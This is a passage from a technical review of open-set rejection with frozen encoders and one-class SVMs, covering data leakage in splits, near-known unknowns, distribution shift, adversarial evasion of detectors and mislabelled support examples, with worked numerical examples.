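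They also found frozen general-purpose encoders poorly suited to this task. In a test with 25 generators and 75 training images from each, the patch network was 91.3% accurate. Replacing the pixels with encoder features reduced accuracy to 55.6% for CLIP and 44.9% for DINOv3. Infantino and colleagues got above 97% with the same two families of encoders, but their test was easier, with ten generators, only images of faces and 500 training images per generator. Encoders trained to recognize what a picture shows may preserve too little of a generator's traces for the harder test, though enough for the easier one.

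### How the data were collected

Case studies are useful for exposing failures, and for comparing rejection rules fairly when every rule uses the same embedding. Their error rates are harder to apply elsewhere because a system may rely on peculiarities of one dataset, as in the traffic study.

Sharma and colleagues' classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.992 when they divided the 5G flows at random into training and test sets, but only 0.567 when they kept all flows from the same recording in the same set. Each recording contained a single application, so a classifier could do well on the random division by recognizing the recording. A decision tree given only the recording's identifier scored 0.983 on that division. The second division was also harder because some applications had only one or two recordings, so one of them, Roblox, appeared in the test set but not in training.

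This also affects rejection, because every unknown application came from its own recordings and the embedding carried information about which recording a flow belonged to. A rule could therefore appear to detect an unknown application when it had only detected an unfamiliar recording. Measuring how often the rule rejects known applications in new recordings would test for this. If it rejects them nearly as often as it rejects unknown applications, the AUROC overstates its ability to detect new applications.

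No single way of dividing the data prevents such errors. On a second dataset, collected from a national backbone network over four weeks, keeping each day's flows together made no difference to the classifier's performance, but testing it only on flows to servers absent from training lowered its macro-F1 from 0.780 to 0.588. Sharma and colleagues suggest training a simple classifier on each identifier alone, such as the server address or the recording, before testing the main system. If one identifier is enough to predict the label, examples that share that identifier should stay together when the data is divided.

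One-class SVMs can have this problem too. Fürst and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a one-class SVM had an F-measure of 0.91 on ToN-IoT, but its features included network addresses, ports and timestamps. The attacks in that dataset came from dedicated machines with fixed addresses, so the SVM may have learned to recognize those machines, which a real attacker would not be using.

Applying a frozen encoder to a different dataset is a stronger test than any split of a single dataset. Sharma and colleagues trained their encoder on the backbone traffic and applied it to the 5G recordings, using the three classes the datasets share. With prototypes from the backbone data, macro-F1 was 0.246, no better than a trivial classifier. It rose to 0.676 with new prototypes computed from five labelled 5G flows per class, and to 0.743 with 100 per class. In the opposite direction, from 5G to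 backbone traffic, five flows raised it only from 0.286 to 0.416.

Livne and colleagues obtained a similar result with images. They froze a network trained on OpenFake and fitted a linear classifier to distinguish nine generators from another collection, only one of which resembled a generator in the training data. Accuracy was 47.7% with one labelled image per generator and 72.0% with ten, compared with 11% for guessing. A few labelled examples from a new dataset can therefore make a frozen encoder much more useful on that dataset. Both experiments were closed-set, however, so neither tested whether those few examples were also enough to reject unknowns.

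## Stress tests with similar unknowns, changed conditions and deliberate attacks

Moving a frozen encoder to new data can make rejection fail for several reasons at once, and controlled tests help separate them. Few of these tests include a one-class SVM, but most of the failures come from the embedding or from measuring how close a query is to known examples, so they affect a one-class SVM too.

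### Unknowns that resemble known classes

If zebra embeddings fall among the buffalo embeddings, any boundary that accepts the buffaloes also accepts the zebras. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *Known Meets Unknown* that rules based on distance to a class centre or prototype can't reliably reject unknowns in or near dense regions of known examples.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a test set of such unknowns from ImageNet's labelling mistakes. An earlier project relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet-1k validation images and assigned none of the 1,000 classes to 2,597 of them. Two annotators examined each of these using a reverse image search, a language model's description and pictures of similar known classes, and a third joined them if they disagreed. They kept an image only if they could name a specific class outside the 1,000, such as the Denison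 barb, a freshwater fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. This left 655 images from 522 classes. More than half show a close relative of the originally labelled class.

Rozumnyi and colleagues then tried 21 rejection scores on each of eight classifiers. The best combination was relative Mahalanobis++ with a linear classifier on a frozen 6.7-billion-parameter DINOv3 encoder. At the threshold that accepted 95% of knowns, it also accepted 64.4% of the unknowns. With only 655 images, that figure could be off by almost four points.

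Earlier test sets were much easier than Fi-ImageNet-1k. With the EVA-02 encoder and the best score for each set, FPR@95 was 1.2% on plants from iNaturalist, 16.9% on NINCO and 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. For the earlier sets, researchers had usually chosen the unknown classes first and collected pictures of them from elsewhere, so a detector could exploit differences in style as well as content. The images in Fi-ImageNet-1k come from the same source as the known images, and each had already misled the people who labelled ImageNet.

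Two other things could explain the gap. This version of EVA-02 was trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the unknowns in some of the earlier sets. ImageNet's training set probably also contains labelling mistakes like those in its validation set, so some classifiers may have learned to label Denison barbs as electric rays.

The remedy that worked best used class names as prototypes, along with a list of other names, and scored each image by the share of its total similarity that fell on the known names. To build the list, Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model for 20 close relatives of each known class, which gave about 19,600 extra names. With this list, FPR@95 for SigLIP 2 fell from 71.8% to 51.3%, while a general word list from a dictionary database reduced it only to 68.9%.

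When they used the correct names of the 522 unknown classes instead, FPR@95 fell from 51.3% to 6.0%. They conclude that the embedding contains enough information and that the list of names is the bottleneck. The first conclusion is convincing, but missing names may not explain the whole drop. A picture of a known animal is more likely to match one of 19,600 close relatives by accident than one of 522 names, and such matches force a looser threshold.

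A one-class SVM uses only pictures of the known classes, so it has no equivalent of these extra names. It can, however, check each known class separately. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) tested a method of this kind, EGUR-A, on frozen DINOv2 embeddings. A linear classifier first proposes a class. EGUR-A then checks whether the query is close enough to that class's examples, closer to them than to any other class's, surrounded mostly by examples of that class, and clearly closer to its prototype than to any other. It keeps only the weakest of these results, so a query can't make up for failing one check by passing another. EGUR-A combines this result with a measure, like ViM's, of how far the query lies outside the main directions of the known data.

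The next table covers only unknowns that the classifier labelled with at least 90% confidence, and shows how many of them each method accepted. On each dataset, all three methods rejected the same share of knowns.

| Dataset | Knowns rejected, % | MSP: confident unknowns accepted, % | ViM, % | EGUR-A, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 41.1 | 26.1 | 24.6 | 19.8 |
| Aircraft | 69.8 | 32.6 | 9.7 | 7.1 |
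| ImageNet, hard unknowns | 23.8 | 84.7 | 36.0 | 33.6 |

EGUR-A did best on all three, but it rejected 70% of the known aircraft, which few users could tolerate. Its advantage over ViM was also limited to confident mistakes. Across all unknowns, it accepted slightly more than ViM did on aircraft and ImageNet.

Setting a separate distance limit for each class seems to help reject unknowns. In a simpler version of the method, switching to global limits raised the share of confident unknown aircraft accepted from 24.1% to 57.7%, although it also lowered the share of knowns rejected from 69.8% to 64.7%. This is some evidence for fitting one SVM per class instead of a pooled one.

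Chen and colleagues also warn that a stronger encoder can make confident mistakes more common. On aircraft, softmax confidence accepted 48.4% of confident unknowns with ResNet-50 and 86.9% with DINOv2. But the system also accepted and correctly labelled only 10.1% of knowns with ResNet-50, compared to 49.5% with DINOv2. The two systems may have rejected very different shares of knowns, so these results don't show that DINOv2 would do worse if both systems rejected the same share.

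### Features the encoder has discarded

The right names could still separate most unknowns from knowns in the Fi-ImageNet-1k images. No rule can separate an unknown from a known if the encoder gives them the same embedding.

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue that when all the training images are of one kind, ordinary training discards the features that distinguish that kind from others. Suppose every training image is a wildlife camera picture of an animal. The encoder has to learn to tell a buffalo from a lion, but not an animal from a fallen branch. It may then give a forked branch nearly the same embedding as a pair of horns.

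They prove this for an idealised encoder that keeps only the information needed to predict the label. If the features common to all training images (the domain features) are independent of the features that determine the class, its embedding contains no information about the domain features.

Real encoders compress less thoroughly. On microscope images of colon tissue, the researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on some tissue types and tested it with unrelated images such as digits, house numbers and chest X-rays. Catching 95% of these unknowns meant rejecting 53.0% of the known images with softmax confidence, but only 12.5% with Mahalanobis distance on the same network. (These figures, like the others from this group, reverse the usual FPR@95.) The embedding had therefore kept a good deal of domain information that softmax confidence did not use.

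The proposed remedy is a filter based on a second, frozen encoder, DINOv2. It rejects any image whose k-NN distance to the training images exceeds that of 99% of the training images. The fine-tuned network then evaluates the rest. With ReAct, a logit-based score that clips unusually large activations, the filter cut the share of known colon images rejected from 61.2% to 0.7%. It made almost no difference for tissue types left out of training, where the share went from 39.0% to 40.6%.

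A frozen encoder on its own detects unrelated images much more reliably than unknown classes from the same dataset. Averaged over ten datasets, k-NN on frozen DINOv2 embeddings had to reject only 0.9% of known-class images to catch unrelated images, but 79.7% to catch unknown classes. A fine-tuned ResNet-50 with Mahalanobis distance had to reject 59.9% to catch unknown classes. A one-class SVM trained on frozen embeddings of tissue images may likewise reject a chest X-ray easily but accept an unfamiliar type of tissue.

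In *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), the same group tried to keep both kinds of information in one network. In their teacher-guided training, a frozen DINOv2 acts as the teacher:

1. Compute the teacher's embedding of each training image and the average for each class.
2. Remove the directions in which the class averages differ. What remains describes the image in ways unrelated to its class.
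3. Train the new network to predict the label and, through a small extra layer, this remainder.
4. Discard the teacher and the extra layer.

The table gives the share of knowns rejected to catch 95% of unknowns, averaged over eight datasets. All results use Mahalanobis distance.

| Network | Unrelated images, % | Unknown classes from the same dataset, % |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 25.6 | 70.1 |
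| ResNet-50, teacher-guided training | 13.9 | 59.1 |
| Frozen DINOv2 | 1.1 | 81.2 |

Teacher-guided training improved both results, but a 59% rejection rate for knowns is still far too high. The training helped less when the student network was also a DINOv2: the figure for unrelated images fell only from 22.3% to 21.5%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a teacher of the same type adds little new information.

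They also found that the network had suppressed the features but not lost them. In 38 of 40 tests with ordinary training, unknown images still varied more than known ones in the directions the network had nearly eliminated.

Five examples per class are too few to train a network this way, and the filter also needs more data. It normally uses the 50 nearest training images and the 99th percentile of their distances, but a 5-way 5-shot task has only 25 images. The choice of encoder is therefore the main defence against missing features.

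### Known classes under changed conditions

An encoder can also keep too much information. If it encodes whether a picture is infrared, the embedding of a buffalo photographed at night moves away from those of the daylight buffaloes. Suppose its cosine to every support example falls from 0.75 to 0.55, while a daylight zebra has a cosine of 0.6. With γ = 1, the one-class SVM gives the buffalo a weighted similarity of 0.407 and the zebra 0.449, so any threshold that accepts the buffalo also accepts the zebra.

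Most benchmarks combine two kinds of mistake, rejecting known classes and accepting unknown ones, in one AUROC. *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners* (2026) reports them separately. The study set a threshold on validation data and kept it fixed while testing known classes under 15 kinds of image corruption. The threshold rejected 35.1% of the mildly corrupted images, 67.9% of the most severely corrupted ones, and 86.3% of images from CIFAR-100, which served as unknowns. A system that rejects most unknowns may therefore also reject most known images when they are severely corrupted.

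Changing the sensor causes similar problems. *OpenEarthSensing* (2025) found that, on satellite and aerial images, existing detectors often misclassified known classes as unknown when the imaging conditions changed.

Some of these rejections are justified. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a system should reject an image of a known class if it is too degraded for the classifier to be reliable. If a night-time picture is so blurred that the classifier can't tell a buffalo from a rhinoceros, rejecting it is better than guessing. Reports of the false-rejection rate should therefore include the classifier's accuracy on the rejected images. If the classifier would have labelled most of them correctly, the threshold is too strict.

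One remedy is to choose an encoder whose embeddings change little with the conditions. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes DINOv2 as nearly blind to blur and noise. The study treats this as a weakness because its goal is to flag corrupted images, but it is an advantage when a system should accept them. The system may still put an accepted image in the wrong class, however, because corruption also reduced the study's measure of class structure in DINOv2 embeddings from 0.243 to 0.112.

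Another remedy is to rely less on overall appearance. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proposes CoOD, a method that examines an object's parts and whether they fit together. In one test, all the known images came from altered versions of ImageNet, and the unknowns were ordinary photographs. AUROC was 59.4% for energy, 64.7% for ViM and 79.6% for CoOD. But CoOD processes only about one image per second, while a method that simply compares images with class names processes 89. A faster version of CoOD reached an AUROC of 68.3%, little better than existing methods.

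If the new conditions shift every embedding by roughly the same vector s, subtracting the mean embedding of the new pictures is a correction that takes less work. If m is the mean embedding of the daylight pictures, the mean for infrared pictures of the same mix of animals is m + s. Subtracting m + s from an infrared embedding x + s leaves x − m, the same result as subtracting m from the daylight embedding x. The infrared pictures don't need labels, so the camera's owners could compute this mean from a few hundred stored images. The correction fails if different species are active at night and by day, because the mean then also reflects the difference in species.

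A fair test needs known and unknown classes under both normal and changed conditions. In many benchmarks, the conditions change only for the known classes or only for the unknown ones, so a detector can succeed or fail by responding to the conditions instead of the class. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) avoids this by matching the conditions of the two groups. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) applies the same corruptions to both.

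### Unknowns altered to look familiar

People who want a detector to accept malicious traffic or a synthetic image may deliberately alter it to get past. With access to the model, an attacker can work out which small changes to an input would lower its rejection score. A bounded acceptance region offers little protection, because the attacker only has to move the input's embedding inside it. A public frozen encoder makes this easier, since anyone can download it and only the support set remains private.

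Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, measured the effect with CIFAR-10 as the known classes. They limited how far the attack could change each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. The table compares two scores, MSP and fDBD, with and without their proposed defence, ROSS. The fDBD score estimates the distance to the classifier's decision boundary.

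| Largest change to a colour value | MSP: AUROC, % | MSP with ROSS, % | fDBD, % | fDBD with ROSS, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.8 | 77.7 | 69.5 | 81.0 |
| 4 | 25.1 | 70.0 | 43.5 | 74.6 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 52.7 | 17.9 | 58.8 |

The reverse attack, which makes known images look foreign, also worked and reduced the AUROC of MSP to 27.9%.

ROSS adds random noise to 25 copies of an image and computes the original score for each. It takes the median, S, and the median absolute deviation, σ, which measures how much the scores vary. Here a high score means a familiar image. If S is above a cut-off c that 95% of knowns exceed, the final score is

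c + (S − c)(1 + λ/σ),

where λ sets the size of the bonus for stability. If S is below c, the score is simply S. Suppose c = 0.6 and λ = 0.05, and a buffalo and an altered zebra both have a median of 0.9. If σ is 0.01 for the buffalo and 0.05 for the zebra, their final scores are 2.4 and 1.2.

ROSS helps a great deal against weak attacks, but against the strongest one it only brings the AUROC back to slightly above chance. It also makes detection worse on unaltered images. With another base score, the AUROC on these images fell from 91.2% to 84.7% when the noise rose from a low level to the recommended one, and to 58.8% at a still higher level. Stoica and colleagues describe the loss at the recommended level as minimal, which understates a drop of more than six points.

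Their main attacks targeted the original score, not ROSS itself. They also tried an attack designed for ROSS, but it was weaker. That is encouraging, but *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) gives a reason for caution. Its score, which also relies on stability, detected attacked images with an AUROC of 0.80 when the attack ignored the detector, but only 0.09 when the attack also aimed for stability.

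In that experiment, only 6% of the attacks still changed the classifier's decision. An attacker who starts with an unknown input may not face the same difficulty, because the attack can succeed with any known label and doesn't have to move the input from one class to another.

Retraining the encoder on attacked examples is a stronger defence. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) trains against attacks on both known and unknown inputs. But this gives up the main convenience of a frozen encoder, which is not having to train it.

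### Mislabelled and planted support examples

A bad support example can harm a one-class SVM during training. With many training examples, the SVM can leave a few outside its boundary, but with five examples and ν at or below 0.2, it can't leave out any, including the bad one.

With five training examples and ν at or below 0.2, no example can fall outside the boundary. Each weight is capped at αᵢ ≤ 1/(νn), where n is the number of examples, and any example outside the boundary has its weight at the cap. If ν is below 0.2, the cap is greater than 1, and no weight can reach it because the weights sum to 1. If ν is exactly 0.2, the cap is 1, and an excluded example would need all the weight. The score would then depend only on similarity to that example, which would give it the highest score of the five, so it could not be outside either.

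Suppose a class's training set has four pictures of buffaloes and one of a zebra mislabelled as a buffalo. Pictures of the same species have a cosine similarity of 0.75, and pictures of different species have one of 0.2. With γ = 1, the corresponding kernel values are 0.607 and 0.202. With ν = 0.2, solving the dual gives each buffalo a weight of 0.153 and the zebra 0.387. All five lie on the boundary, and the zebra gets the most weight because it is least like the others.

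| ν | Weight on the mislabelled zebra | Weighted similarity of a new buffalo | Weighted similarity of a new zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.450 | 0.358 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.450 | 0.358 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.472 | 0.337 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.526 | 0.283 |

With five genuine buffaloes, the last two columns would be 0.607 and 0.202 for every ν. At ν = 0.2, the mislabelled zebra reduces the gap between them by about three-quarters. Raising ν to 0.5 changes nothing. The zebra falls outside the boundary only when ν exceeds about 0.52, and it still has the largest weight allowed. It does the least harm at ν = 1, where all the pictures have equal weight.

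The damage to a calibrated threshold can be worse. In leave-one-out scoring, the mislabelled zebra scores 0.202 and each buffalo scores 0.444. A threshold low enough to accept all five support examples would also accept the new zebra, which scores 0.358. Ignoring the lowest of the five scores gives a threshold just below 0.444, which accepts the new buffalo and rejects the new zebra. But if the support set were clean, ignoring the lowest score would discard the best evidence of how much the class varies.

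Larger datasets don't always solve the problem. *Data Depth as a Risk* (2025) fitted a one-class SVM to 200 points after replacing 10% of them with points from a separate cluster. Even with ν = 0.15, which allows the SVM to exclude more training points than were replaced, it accepted new points from the bad cluster. The bad points were close together, so each made the others look familiar. An attacker could exploit the same effect by planting several similar pictures in the training data.

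Binary SVMs can fail in a related way. *Outliers and the Hard-Margin Linear SVM in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings* (2026) studies SVMs that must classify every training example correctly, much as a one-class SVM with a small ν must accept every training example. It proves that once a class contains more than a critical number of outliers, its genuine examples can lose all influence on the boundary.

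Contamination isn't always so harmful. In industrial inspection tests, *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) replaced 16% of the normal training images with defective ones, and the best detector's AUROC fell only from 89.2% to 84.7%. But in a class with five training images, one bad image makes up 20% of the data, and the other four are too few to outweigh it if the method favours unusual examples.

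Ignoring extreme values can limit the damage from altered support examples. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a few-shot classifier called LeFCert. For each class, LeFCert computes the query's distances to the support examples, discards the largest and smallest, and averages the rest. It combines this average with the query's distance to the class's name, on the assumption that an attacker cannot change the name. It is then possible to calculate whether any change to a given number of support examples could alter the predicted label.

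For 92% of the test images in tiered-ImageNet, LeFCert gave a correct label that no attack altering three examples could change. An earlier method that didn't use class names did this for 70%. Both results are for closed-set classification, so they don't guarantee correct rejection of unknowns.

The same trimming can be applied to a rejection score. In the example with the mislabelled zebra, discarding the highest and lowest of a query's five similarities leaves an average of 0.607 for the new buffalo and 0.202 for the new zebra, the same as if all five support pictures had been genuine. This protects against one bad picture. Discarding the two highest and two lowest leaves only the median, which protects against two, but no rule of this kind can protect against three bad pictures out of five.

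Trimming also works against one of the simplest remedies for changed conditions, which is to include a picture taken in those conditions. If the support set has four daylight buffaloes and one infrared buffalo, an infrared query may resemble only the infrared example, and trimming discards that similarity. You can't tell a mislabelled zebra from a buffalo photographed at night from the similarities alone, but with only five pictures per class, a person can easily check the pictures.
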